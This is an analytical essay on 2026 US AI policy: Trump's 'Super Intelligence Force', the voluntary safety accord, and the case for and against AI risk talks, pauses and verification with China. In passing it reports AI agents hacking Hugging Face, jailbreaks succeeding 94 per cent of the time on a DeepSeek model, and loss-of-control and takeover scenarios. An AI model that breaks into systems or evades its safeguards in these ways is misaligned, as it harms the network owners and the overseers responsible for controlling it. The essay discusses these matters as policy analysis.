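Over the summer of 2026, the administration moved towards a loose federal framework for releasing frontier models. A year earlier, the Action Plan had asked for little more than joint testing with developers. But when the heads of AI companies called for a slower pace in September, Trump dismissed the idea of an AI takeover as a "hoax" in social media posts. According to the Czech news site iDNES.cz (2026), he does not share experts' fear of losing control of AI and says that nobody can slow its development.

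If AI takeover is a hoax, slowing down has drawbacks and almost no benefit, and a Chinese offer to slow down together would be worth little. But other dangers remain. An AI system can break into a power company's network without attempting a takeover, and terrorists can misuse a model that follows their instructions. So Trump could call takeover a hoax and, without contradicting himself, announce an incident channel with China eleven days after posting that whoever wins AI wins.

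Trump also ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "AI". Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton* calls this an attempt to "rebrand" the technology. The change blurs what the government is trying to win, because the new term also covers ordinary AI products, and a country could lead the world in "super intelligence" by selling more of them, such as office software.

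On 29 September Trump signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence" with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which had taken over his AI company xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises it as a promise of internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is not legally enforceable.

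### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate the government's work on AI. Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a corporate lawyer who ran the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term. The other members include the head of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. It was to consult AI companies, consumers and religious organisations, among others, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump gave it 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the government should do about them. The report is due on 1 February 2027, counting from the announcement.

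"The risk of not being first is high," Clayton told The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* He had already rejected a pause, saying it would be unwise to back away while other countries kept developing the technology. According to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, he thinks existing consumer protection and product liability laws can deal with the harms of AI. Those laws mostly help after someone has been hurt, so they are better suited to a faulty chatbot than to an AI system that attacks a hospital's network.

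Clayton's model is aviation, where he says the United States promoted both the industry and its safety. The comparison is good, but it supports stricter rules than the administration's. An airliner cannot carry passengers until a regulator has certified the design, and government investigators examine every serious crash. The United States and China also both belong to a United Nations agency that sets common safety standards for aviation. American aircraft makers did very well under this system.

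The Force held its first meeting in mid-October. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), an article on a conservative news site, reports that the Force adopted a charter and asked the president's science advisers to study three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The third area is notable because the president calls AI takeover a hoax. The government's own advisers can investigate whether companies can control their models without believing in a takeover, but the study allows them to report that the danger is real.

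On 3 December members of the Force met the six signatories to set deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By the end of the year each company is to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models and announce how it will stop them from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways". Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date. The Force's report is due the next day.

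The dates make the accord easier to check, since the public can see in January whether a company has named an auditor, but the White House mentioned no penalty for missing a deadline. The dates are less useful for judging how good the controls will be, because each company sets its own minimum standard and chooses its own auditor. A company that fears falling behind its rivals has a reason to keep its standard low.

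The Force had also told the laboratories to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). Those reports also matter for the talks with Beijing, because Washington has agreed to tell China about serious AI incidents. Private companies own nearly all frontier models, so American officials will often have nothing to pass on unless a company tells them first.

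## Why does the doctrine treat risk talks as concessions?

Washington has agreed to tell Beijing about serious AI incidents, and some supporters of the race doctrine already consider that a concession. They reason that the leading country has more to lose than the trailing one from shared information and shared limits. Few of them oppose all talks, but they worry about what Beijing would ask for and what the talks could turn into.

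Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic, of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, come closest to opposing talks outright. In *Cooperate or Compete?* (Force Distance Times, 2024), published two months before the Geneva meeting, they called hopes of cooperating with the Chinese Communist Party on AI "a fool's errand". They argued that the party treats one country's gain in AI as the other's loss, and that China should have to earn cooperation.

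Others are more open to talks. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, called a dialogue "welcome news" in May 2026 but opposed any formal agreement. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire proposed a dialogue confined to safety, alongside "maximum pressure" through tighter chip controls. He had led AI policy towards China on Biden's National Security Council and worked on Russian arms control during Trump's first term. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security told the Los Angeles Times in September 2026 that the administration was "ready to engage, but rightfully cautious". Even the Carnegie Endowment (2026), which supports talks, considers scepticism appropriate after Geneva.

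Critics of the talks give five reasons between them, and a person can accept any one without the rest. They argue that limits constrain the leading country most, that China will want chips in return, that an agreement nobody can verify binds only the country that keeps it, that talks expose American capabilities and methods, and that talks give China equal standing and time to catch up.

### Limits and the leader

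A cap on AI capability stops the leading country first, while the follower can keep improving until it reaches the cap. The R Street Institute warns that if the United States limits its own companies, other countries can use the time to catch up or pull ahead. In September 2026, Trump rejected calls for a slowdown because he feared that regulation would cede ground to China.

How much a limit sets back the leader depends on the form of the limit. In a hypothetical case, the best American model is six months ahead of the best Chinese one, and both countries advance at the same steady pace except when they pause.

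| Arrangement | American lead afterwards |
|---|---|
| A three-month pause that both countries keep | 6 months |
| A three-month pause that only the United States keeps | 3 months |
| A shared ceiling at the current American level | 6 months at first, none once China reaches the ceiling |
| An incident channel | 6 months |

According to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026), seventeen Democratic senators asked Trump to consider a mutual pause before he met Xi that September. If both countries kept it, neither would gain on the other. Under a ceiling, the United States would stop at once and China would stop six months later, when it had caught up. The objection therefore applies to ceilings and one-sided pauses, but not to a pause that both countries keep.

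The table may also exaggerate how much a country loses by stopping alone. Followers learn from leaders by reading their papers and training on their models' answers, so once a leader stops, its followers have less and less left to learn. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) includes this effect in a mathematical model of two countries whose AI systems are starting to automate AI research. In the model's main example, the follower is six months behind and gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from the leader. If the leader stops completely, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, not six. Gan chose these numbers to illustrate a scenario, not as estimates.

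Chinese strategists have the opposite complaint. McGuire reports that leading Chinese military thinkers describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. The Korea Times column *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) reports that an account linked to China's state broadcaster warned in 2026 that AI safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country. Both fears make sense, but about different agreements, because a mutual pause would keep China in second place while a ceiling would let it catch up. If negotiators ever discussed a limit, they would probably fight hardest over whether it should be a pause or a ceiling.

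### Chips in return

De la Bruyère and Picarsic predicted that Beijing would offer cooperation on AI safety in exchange for easier access to American technology and data, then break the agreement and demand further concessions for complying with it. McGuire thinks the Chinese showed this attitude at the Geneva talks. He says the Americans described the gravest shared risks, while China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. However, the White House list of delegates also includes officials from China's science and industry ministries.

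The two governments' requests before the September 2026 summit fit the same pattern. Tech Trenches' *Why the US Wants an AI Deal With China*, a newsletter drawing on Reuters and Nikkei reports, says that Washington wanted help against AI-directed cyberattacks and planned to complain about distillation. Beijing's clearest request was for looser export controls.

Trading chips for safety promises would favour China, which could use the chips to train models for years but drop the promises within a week. Leaders who want something to announce at a summit might accept such a trade anyway.

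Under Gan's model, giving China chips in exchange for a pause would make the pause harder to enforce, which is another reason to refuse. In the model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it from secretly breaking a pause takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

But the United States can discuss AI risks without offering concessions in return, as Biden's officials did. The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade* reports that Jamieson Greer, Trump's trade representative, said export controls were not on the agenda when the two governments discussed AI in September. Refusing to talk would not have protected the controls either, since Trump allowed H200 sales in December 2025, five months before he and Xi agreed to begin AI talks.

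It is also unclear how much Beijing would concede to get American chips, given its reluctance to depend on Nvidia. MacCarthy (2026), who favours looser controls, argues in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* that Chinese leaders do not want American chips in the country's AI systems. Tech Trenches adds that Beijing has separately asked for relief from export controls on high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese companies need for their own AI processors. This request is what one would expect from a government trying to do without Nvidia. Officials who fear linkage should therefore worry more about memory and chipmaking tools than about finished chips.

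### What if Beijing cheats?

McGuire considers any agreement that constrained Chinese AI "impossible to verify" and thinks China would be unlikely to keep it. The R Street Institute says inspectors could not judge a model's abilities by counting its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and that a research programme that obeys a treaty looks the same as one that breaks it. A limit would then restrict only the country that complied with it.

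R Street supports this with two treaties from the last century. One is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, in which the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their battleship tonnage. R Street argues that the treaty favoured the country willing to leave it, because the other navies had spent years planning around the limits by the time Japan withdrew in 1934 and began to build freely.

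The Washington Naval Treaty is a weaker example of a harmful concession than this argument suggests. It allowed Japan only three-fifths of the American battleship tonnage, which protected the American lead over Japan while it lasted. Japan also left openly, giving notice in December 1934, and the limits stayed in force until the end of 1936, so its rivals had two years to prepare. American weakness in the early 1930s came partly from Congress, which had not funded all the ships that the naval treaties allowed and did not authorise building up to the limits until 1934.

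Two years' notice of withdrawal was useful in a naval treaty because a battleship took years to build, but it would be too long for an AI treaty. If China gave the same notice and kept working in the meantime, it could make up a six-month deficit several times over. A pause in AI development would need a notice period of weeks, or a right for each country to resume work as soon as the other did.

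R Street's second example is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Soviet Union signed and then secretly violated on an enormous scale. This is much better evidence for R Street's argument, because other governments did not see the violation coming. But the convention had no inspectors, so its failure is not evidence that inspections fail. The United States had also already renounced biological weapons in 1969, so the treaty did not make it give up any weapons it still wanted. It lost by misjudging the danger from a rival it believed had disarmed.

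The United States and China would be giving up something they want if they limited frontier AI, so an unverified pause would be worse for the United States than the Biological Weapons Convention was. R Street is right to reject such a pause.

### What does undetected cheating cost?

In the illustration with a six-month lead, let *p* be the probability that China breaks the three-month pause from the first day and is never detected. The expected American loss is then roughly 3*p* months of lead. If *p* is 10 per cent, that is 0.3 months, or about nine days.

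Even imperfect inspections can reduce the loss. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that China cheats. Without inspectors, the United States expects to lose half of three months, or 1.5 months. If inspectors have an 80 per cent chance of discovering the cheating after one month, and American laboratories then resume work, there is a 40 per cent chance that China cheats for one month and a 10 per cent chance that it cheats for all three. The expected loss falls to 0.7 months, or about three weeks. Inspections reduce the loss only if they can uncover cheating before the three months are over.

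These averages suit someone who values each month of lead about equally, but not someone who expects a decisive advantage. If the pause lasted 12 months and China cheated throughout, China would end up six months ahead. At a *p* of 10 per cent the expected loss is 1.2 months, but someone who expects a decisive advantage would see a 10 per cent chance of permanent defeat. That person could reasonably reject a long pause and still accept a short one.

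Long pauses have another weakness in Gan's model. Companies keep installing chips during a pause, so a country that breaks the pause later can advance faster. The follower's time to catch a stopped leader falls from 12 months at the start to under six months after two years. Eventually, after about 19 months in the main example, neither country gains enough from the pause to justify the monitoring needed to deter cheating. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps the pause worthwhile for almost 32 months, while doubling it means the pause isn't worthwhile even at the start. The AI Futures Project's proposed five-year pause would need far cheaper monitoring or other changes to last.

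The sources support different views of how likely Beijing is to cheat. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a superintelligence powerful enough to defeat a nuclear-armed state would also be a mortal danger to the state that built it, if that state lost control of it. Two governments that understood this would be in a trust dilemma, in which each prefers joint restraint and races only because it expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each does better by cheating whatever the other does. McGuire, however, thinks Chinese leaders are driven by the fear of falling further behind. Leaders with that fear would be tempted to cheat even on a pause they thought wise.

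### What could inspectors count?

R Street says AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, but researchers who study verification propose computing power as the equivalent. A treaty could, for example, forbid training runs above a certain amount of computation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses this measure because the science of judging a model's safety directly is still immature. In the AI Futures Project's plan, as Gan describes it, each country would declare its computing power, and inspectors would count chips, audit data centres and confine training to the audited sites.

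Tonnage was also an imperfect measure, and Japan built cruisers that exceeded the limit. Computing power has a more serious flaw because better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given ability every year, so negotiators would have to keep lowering the threshold. A government could also hide a cluster, or run forbidden research on machines it had declared were for serving customers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of checks to cover these gaps, including accounting for the computation each chip performs and protecting whistleblowers from the state. It adds that the field has many mechanisms but no clear account of how to combine them.

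Katzke and Futerman are more confident. They expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI and to stand apart from the rest of the economy, and both conditions have helped arms inspectors in the past. A secret government laboratory in the desert would meet them, but companies today develop AI on chips and in data centres much like those they use for paying customers.

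Neither country has the laws that intrusive inspections would require. The analyst Poe Zhao explained in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that Chinese regulators can examine a developer's training data and algorithms, but the rules give no independent evaluator a continuing role inside a laboratory. American regulations don't create such a role either, though Amodei has proposed one. Admitting inspectors from a rival state would be a large further step.

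Nobody can verify a limit on frontier development today, but it is too strong to call verification impossible. McGuire himself expects that once the United States is much further ahead, Beijing would keep an agreement because superior American models would help Washington detect violations. If better AI can detect cheating, verification is a technical problem that research might solve.

### What would the other side learn?

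Checking whether a country is keeping an agreement means looking inside its programme. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Gan cites, argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten security. The problem is acute in AI, where the secret may be a method short enough to write on one page. A country that learns how a missile works still has to build a factory to make it, but a laboratory that learns a better way to train models could start using it within days.

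Writers at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies cite Westinghouse, the American nuclear company, as an example of the danger. In 2006 China agreed to base its nuclear power programme on the company's AP1000 reactor. Over the next decade, they write, entities tied to the Chinese government stole technical and design data from Westinghouse, and by 2020 China had a state-owned competitor. The case is a strong warning against joint research with China but weaker evidence against official talks, because Westinghouse was selling the technology at issue, while the Americans who went to Geneva had ruled out technical collaboration in advance.

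Nuclear inspectors have found ways to check weapons without learning too much about them. Under New START, an American-Russian treaty of 2010, the host would open the front of a missile but put a soft cover over the warheads, so that inspectors could count them without learning their design. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) argues that similar precautions could make inspections of AI chips tolerable. Inspectors could plausibly count chips without learning sensitive details. It is harder to show what the chips are computing without revealing how, and no government has yet relied on a method for doing this.

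Talks also give Washington information. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes former American officials who expect talks to reveal Chinese advances and weaknesses. The United States might gain more than China from comparing safety tests. Chinese officials can already read the long test reports that leading American laboratories publish, but only five of China's ten leading developers reported safety results with any release over the past year, according to Concordia AI research cited by The Korea Times. American delegates would still have to keep quiet about some tests, particularly those that show how close a model is to a dangerous ability.

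### Standing and time

The last objection applies even to a meeting that produces nothing. By meeting China as one of two AI powers, the United States treats it as an equal whose views on the rules matter. De la Bruyère and Picarsic fear that Beijing would use this status to shape global standards in favour of its own companies. If Washington also held back while the talks continued, China could use the delay to catch up.

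Seth Center, who led the State Department's delegation in Geneva, thinks China sought geopolitical advantage there. In an interview published as WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026), he said Beijing might see American companies' calls to slow down as a chance to sell Chinese models around the world, without discussing their safety, while the United States dealt with the dangers of AI. He still favours cooperation on a few narrow security risks, provided Washington can verify China's promises.

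China would gain time this way only if American laboratories slowed down, and officials can meet without that happening. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026 followed the companies' own security failures, not a request from diplomats. The loss of standing is real but hard to measure. Beijing can already seek influence elsewhere, through the World AI Cooperation Organization it has proposed and two United Nations initiatives it supports. In public, Bessent also does not treat the two countries as equals, calling them "the number one and the number two AI powers".

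McGuire would widen America's lead over China before any serious negotiation. He puts the lead at eight months and thinks much tighter export controls could stretch it to 18 or 24. He estimates that China will produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power this year as American companies have. It therefore depends on imports, rented chips and smuggling, all of which Washington could restrict further. He argues that once Beijing saw a wide and growing gap, it would accept an agreement even if it placed only modest limits on American AI.

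Kyle Chan of Brookings told the Los Angeles Times that China seemed more willing to discuss an agreement as it appeared to fall behind. Remler suggested the reverse, saying it would be "a huge leap" to think that Beijing would want a negotiated solution to uncontrollable AI, "particularly from a perceived position of disadvantage". If Chinese strategists see arms control as a way for the strong to stay strong, a wider gap would make them more suspicious.

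Cold War history is also inconclusive. McGuire notes that Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The United States had far more nuclear weapons at the time, which fits his theory, but he attributes the change to the fright of the crisis. The two countries first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up.

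McGuire's plan also depends on American restraint, but with a two-year lead and better controls, Washington would have little reason to accept limits on its own AI. The *Mechanisms* report similarly concedes that international cooperation may be unnecessary if export controls and strong cybersecurity preserve the American lead. McGuire would reply that terrorists with a biological weapon threaten both the United States and China, and he thinks addressing such dangers will eventually require cooperation.

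### Which talks do these reasons count against?

The five reasons apply very unevenly to the forms that talks can take.

| Reason | Exchange of views | Incident channel | Shared testing practice | Declared limit on use | Verified limit on development |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binds the leader most | No | No | No, while it is voluntary | Only if the US wanted that use | Yes, except for a pause both keep |
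| Chips in return | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, and Beijing could ask for more |
| Undetected cheating | No promise to break | China could hide incidents | China could misdescribe its tests | Yes | Yes, where inspections fail |
| Exposes methods | Slightly | Depends on the detail reported | Yes | Hardly | Yes, through inspections |
| Standing and time | Standing | Standing | Standing | Standing | Both |

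The worry that a limit will make the United States lose its lead barely applies to a conversation or a channel for reporting incidents. If China hid an accident, American officials would know at least as much about it as they would without a channel. They might have shared an incident of their own and received nothing in return, but they could share less next time.

A declared limit on use is an intermediate case. McGuire thought nuclear launch decisions were probably the only military use of AI that both countries would agree to restrict, because each would want the advantage in the others. The broader understanding Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting would prove McGuire wrong if the two governments put it in writing and kept to it.

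Someone who opposes even an exchange of views has to rely mainly on arguments about linkage, exposure and standing. American officials have considerable control over the first two, because they decide what to trade and what to disclose. Objections on those two grounds are therefore about the negotiators. A critic who expects Trump's team to allow chip sales in exchange for favorable press has reason to worry, given its record on the H20 and H200.

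R Street warns that talks can drift into binding limits, and notes that both treaties it cites began as dialogue. It also worries about Bessent leading the talks, because finance officials might negotiate binding commitments that look like summit results. It thinks the Treasury is suited to negotiating tariffs but not technical standards for AI safety. It considers the Cold War hotline the right model because it kept rivals in contact without producing arms control. But the hotline and the test ban date from the same summer, and the people who wanted one often wanted the other. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent plans an exchange of testing methods. That exchange could likewise grow into a common minimum standard, which would be the first result of the talks to bind American companies.

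The United States could refuse at that point or any other. A formal treaty would also need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, so the country is unlikely to end up in one without anyone noticing, though an informal promise made at a summit needs no vote.

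## Who argues that talks serve American interests?

Some advocates of talks with China also want the United States to stay ahead in AI. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, wrote that neither country could safely race ahead without engaging the other on the grave risks to security. In 2022 he had called for "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Other advocates think the race itself is a mistake. These advocates share little except the belief that the United States would gain from talking even to a rival it does not trust.

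### Comparing notes without bargaining

To address the fear of a bad bargain, MacCarthy and Schonander proposed talks without bargaining in July 2026. Government experts from the two countries would meet regularly to explain how they assess and reduce particular risks. Neither country would adopt a test or restrain its developers on condition that the other did the same. MacCarthy and Schonander credit this framework to Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who calls it "AI safety in parallel" and explained it nine days later in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026).

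The experts would start with models that help people attack computer systems, models that help them make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and models whose mistakes could damage critical infrastructure. MacCarthy and Schonander would leave out export controls and Chinese access to American models, and would postpone any discussion of red lines. They also would not press China to give up open-weight models, because Beijing would see that as an attempt to hold back its industry. McGuire wants the dialogue to produce agreements that constrain Chinese AI, and the industry analyst Paul Triolo hopes it will define limits on AI-enabled cyber operations and military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander think McGuire and Triolo expect too much of governments that barely trust each other.

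Americans would benefit from talks because Chinese models can hurt them. Knight and Singer (2026), in *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, cite American government research on R1-0528, a version of DeepSeek's R1. Standard tricks for bypassing safeguards worked 94 per cent of the time on R1-0528 and 8 per cent of the time on comparable American models. Anyone can download R1-0528, so criminals in the United States can use it as easily as criminals in China. If American advice led Chinese developers to build better safeguards, Americans would be safer even if they learned nothing in return.

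Sheehan adds that officials who know nothing about the other country's safety work will assume the worst, which pushes them to race harder. He thinks a long technical conversation shows American officials whether their Chinese counterparts understand a risk and have worked on it, and he does not ask the Americans to believe Chinese promises. If the Chinese side only wants to trade safety measures for chips, he thinks the Americans should walk away.

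Knight and Singer would protect American secrets by letting the two countries share how they look for risks but not what they find. In one kind of test, researchers measure whether an AI model helps people of varying skill make a dangerous compound, or a harmless substitute for it, faster than they could with published papers alone. The two governments could discuss how to secure the laboratory and which substitute to use. They would withhold the methods that got the model to help and the biological knowledge that makes its help dangerous. Knight and Singer would similarly let the governments discuss safeguards such as filters that sit outside a finished model, but not methods that require access to its inner workings.

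This rule withholds the American techniques for getting past a model's refusals, which may be what Chinese testers need most. A test for dangerous abilities works only if the testers try hard to get the model to misbehave, because a dangerous model may refuse a clumsy request and pass. A Chinese laboratory with the American test design but without these techniques could wrongly conclude that its model was safe. If it had the techniques, it would also know how to get more out of its own models and how to misuse American ones.

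Sheehan admits that testing for an ability can be hard to separate from building it. He proposes sharing methods that improve safety much more than capability. He would want even an adversary to have a technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable. The rule is sensible, but nobody can measure either percentage reliably, so for many techniques the two sides would have to guess.

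During the Cold War, American scientists told the Soviet Union about technology to prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Knight and Singer cite this as a precedent, but it was an easier case than AI, because a lock on a warhead does not make the weapon more powerful. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that AI safety technology frequently has other uses. It still supports starting talks early, because earlier contacts helped the Americans and Soviets cooperate on nuclear safety, and a lack of them hindered cooperation with China and Pakistan. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, argue that the danger to national security depends on the area of cooperation, so officials would have to decide topic by topic whether to cooperate.

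### A floor under the competition

Mark Beall, the Pentagon's first director of AI strategy and policy, now heads the AI Policy Network. He travelled to China before the May 2026 summit as a sceptic of broad cooperation. He proposed a "competition floor" in *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, a column for the conservative website Townhall.

Above the floor, the United States would compete as hard as it could for market share, models, chips and technical standards. It would tighten export controls and keep Pax Silica, its supply-chain alliance. Below the floor, the two governments would cooperate on two dangers that cross borders: people turning AI into a weapon, and runaway AI. Beall wanted only two things from the summit itself: a sentence in a joint statement acknowledging shared AI risk, and an official on each side with the authority to work out the rest.

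Beall presents this as a way to refuse a concession. Xi had asked Trump for the two countries to be "partners, not rivals", which Beall took as a request to ease American pressure. With a floor, Trump could take the danger seriously and keep the pressure on. Beall concluded that the pressure was working after his Chinese hosts complained to him about export controls, limits on renting chips remotely and restrictions on particular companies, and then asked to talk about managing risk instead of competing.

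The argument about leverage is the weakest part of Beall's case. He says the Geneva talks produced nothing because the United States had no leverage, but the Biden administration had restricted chip sales to China 19 months earlier and had since tightened the rules. Leverage works partly by offering to ease the pressure in return for something, and Beall wants the controls to tighten whatever China does. He also argues that fear of AI is enough to get Beijing to negotiate. That would make leverage unnecessary, but if he is wrong, his policy leaves the United States with nothing to offer.

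It is also hard to say where the floor is, because automated AI research is both the fastest way to win the competition above it and the most likely route to runaway AI. A government that accelerates "as hard as it can" will eventually have to decide whether it is competing or risking runaway AI.

One of Beall's anecdotes suggests that Beijing might be wary of the offer. When he told a Chinese counterpart that Washington and Moscow had needed more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build nuclear coordination, the counterpart replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union."

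Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, had already argued for combining competition with a narrow deal, but they wanted Washington to reassure Beijing that it did not mean to destabilise China's government. They feared that Chinese leaders who saw American AI as a threat to their rule might cut corners on safety or speed up plans to invade Taiwan. They thought Trump was well placed to offer this reassurance because he cared less than his predecessors about spreading a liberal international order. They also expected export controls only to delay powerful Chinese AI, so they thought Washington would eventually need an understanding with Beijing. Washington would find it difficult to offer this reassurance while tightening controls as Beall proposes.

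### Employees ask for brakes

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures within days. The signers included Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to found his own company.

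They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted to make it possible to slow down, because every company and every country is under pressure not to do so alone. They did not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder pointed out. Fortune (2026) found the wording "careful and slightly vague", which probably helped to attract so many signatures. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request.

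In September the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, applied the letter's request to the coming talks with China. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposes five results to work towards:

1. a line for urgent warnings about AI safety, which it calls an "AI red phone";
2. a shared definition of a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI, as opposed to ordinary competition, that would require both countries to slow down;
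3. a working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting;
4. a joint declaration that research on keeping AI under control is a public good, with a commitment by both countries to publish it;
5. a statement by Trump and Xi on the risk of losing control of AI.

The proposal assumes that the two governments share an interest and does not require them to trust each other. An AI system that caused nationwide chaos could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. The think tank suspects that Beijing worries less about Chinese laboratories, which it believes it can control, than about an American company rushing out a model under pressure from investors. It therefore proposes that American officials begin with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack and take questions.

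The Center for American Progress wants Scott Bessent to ask the Chinese on what terms they would pause AI development. Bessent said on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If that is his only objection, he has a reason to ask. The Center doesn't want either government to agree to a pause yet, but it wants both to have workable options in case human control of AI begins to fail.

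The proposal is vague about what pacing would involve. Neither the letter nor the think tank specifies whether it means a mutual pause, which would preserve the American lead, or a shared ceiling, which would let China catch up. Until someone does, American officials cannot judge whether pacing is a concession. The proposed working group could study the choice, but the companies would be automating more of their research in the meantime.

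Publishing control research is the most generous of the five proposals. The think tank might favour it even if China published nothing, because safer Chinese models would protect Americans too. The think tank also claims that such research gives no long-term competitive advantage, but this is doubtful. A technique that makes a model follow instructions reliably also makes it a better product, and a company that can control its automated researchers can give them more work. The United States would still get safer Chinese models, but it might lose part of its lead.

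### A race that defeats its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to. They don't defend the assumptions behind the race. They accept them and work out what follows:

1. A race makes sense only if the first country to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and if governments understand this and act to survive.
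2. The advantage has to arrive suddenly, or other countries would keep up or intervene.
3. Nuclear powers would therefore treat an American project as a threat to their existence, because it could cancel their ability to retaliate. They might attack it before it finished, as *Superintelligence Strategy* also warns, and hope that a limited attack would not bring a nuclear reply.
4. The United States could escape this danger in three ways, none of them comforting. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race. The project might stay secret, but Soviet spies penetrated even the Manhattan Project. Or China might think it could win, but then the race would be too close to leave any time for safety.
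5. A sudden leap in ability also gives researchers very little time to learn how to control the result, so its makers are more likely to lose control of it.
6. If they kept control, a handful of people would have the same decisive advantage over the rest of America as America had over China. They could stage a coup, which would end the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate the resulting trust dilemma with made-up payoffs. If both countries hold back, each gets 10 points. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country that expects its rival to hold back should do the same, since 10 is more than 2. If it expects its rival to race, it should race too, since 1 is more than 0.

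These payoffs also determine how much trust is needed. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine, or about 11 per cent. That is why the two think inspections could be far from perfect and still support an agreement.

The 11 per cent depends heavily on the 2 points for racing alone. If a lone winner got 9 points, the required confidence would rise to 50 per cent. If it got more than 10, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did. In another, much less hopeful example from Katzke and Futerman, the American government sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America does not, and it considers the two outcomes equally bad. That government would race, and by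 the same arithmetic it should hold back only if it were at least 90 per cent sure that China would too. Katzke and Futerman reply that adding the risks of war and of a coup makes racing much less attractive, but the two countries' leaders would have to believe in those risks, and Trump calls an AI takeover a hoax.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. In its model of the race to AGI, the rivals race however large the possible catastrophe is. If the catastrophe would hit everyone, a country that expects its rival to go ahead anyway gains little safety by holding back, so a larger disaster doesn't change its choice. This is close to the outcome in *The Manhattan Trap* in which both countries race. More frightening evidence would not stop two governments in that position from racing unless each also had some reason to expect restraint from the other.

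Other researchers have extended the case against racing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise accepts much of its opponents' worldview and still concludes that racing faces severe problems. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. These arguments don't apply to the race for customers or for the best factories. Katzke and Futerman say the United States can pursue a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence.

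### Would each country stop on its own?

*The Hopium Wars*, Max Tegmark's reply to Amodei's entente strategy, relies less on agreement between governments. Tegmark distinguishes an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both lose if either finishes. He considers the race to AGI a suicide race because nobody yet knows how to control AGI.

Instead, he wants each country to go "full steam ahead" with tool AI, meaning AI that people can control and that helps them with specific goals, such as finding drugs or driving cars. Each government would set domestic safety standards, as it does for medicines and aircraft. A developer of AGI would have to show in numbers that the system was safe enough, just as a manufacturer has to prove that a jet engine fails less than once in a million hours. No developer could currently pass such a test for AGI,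 so none could release it. For the most dangerous systems, the rules would also cover development.
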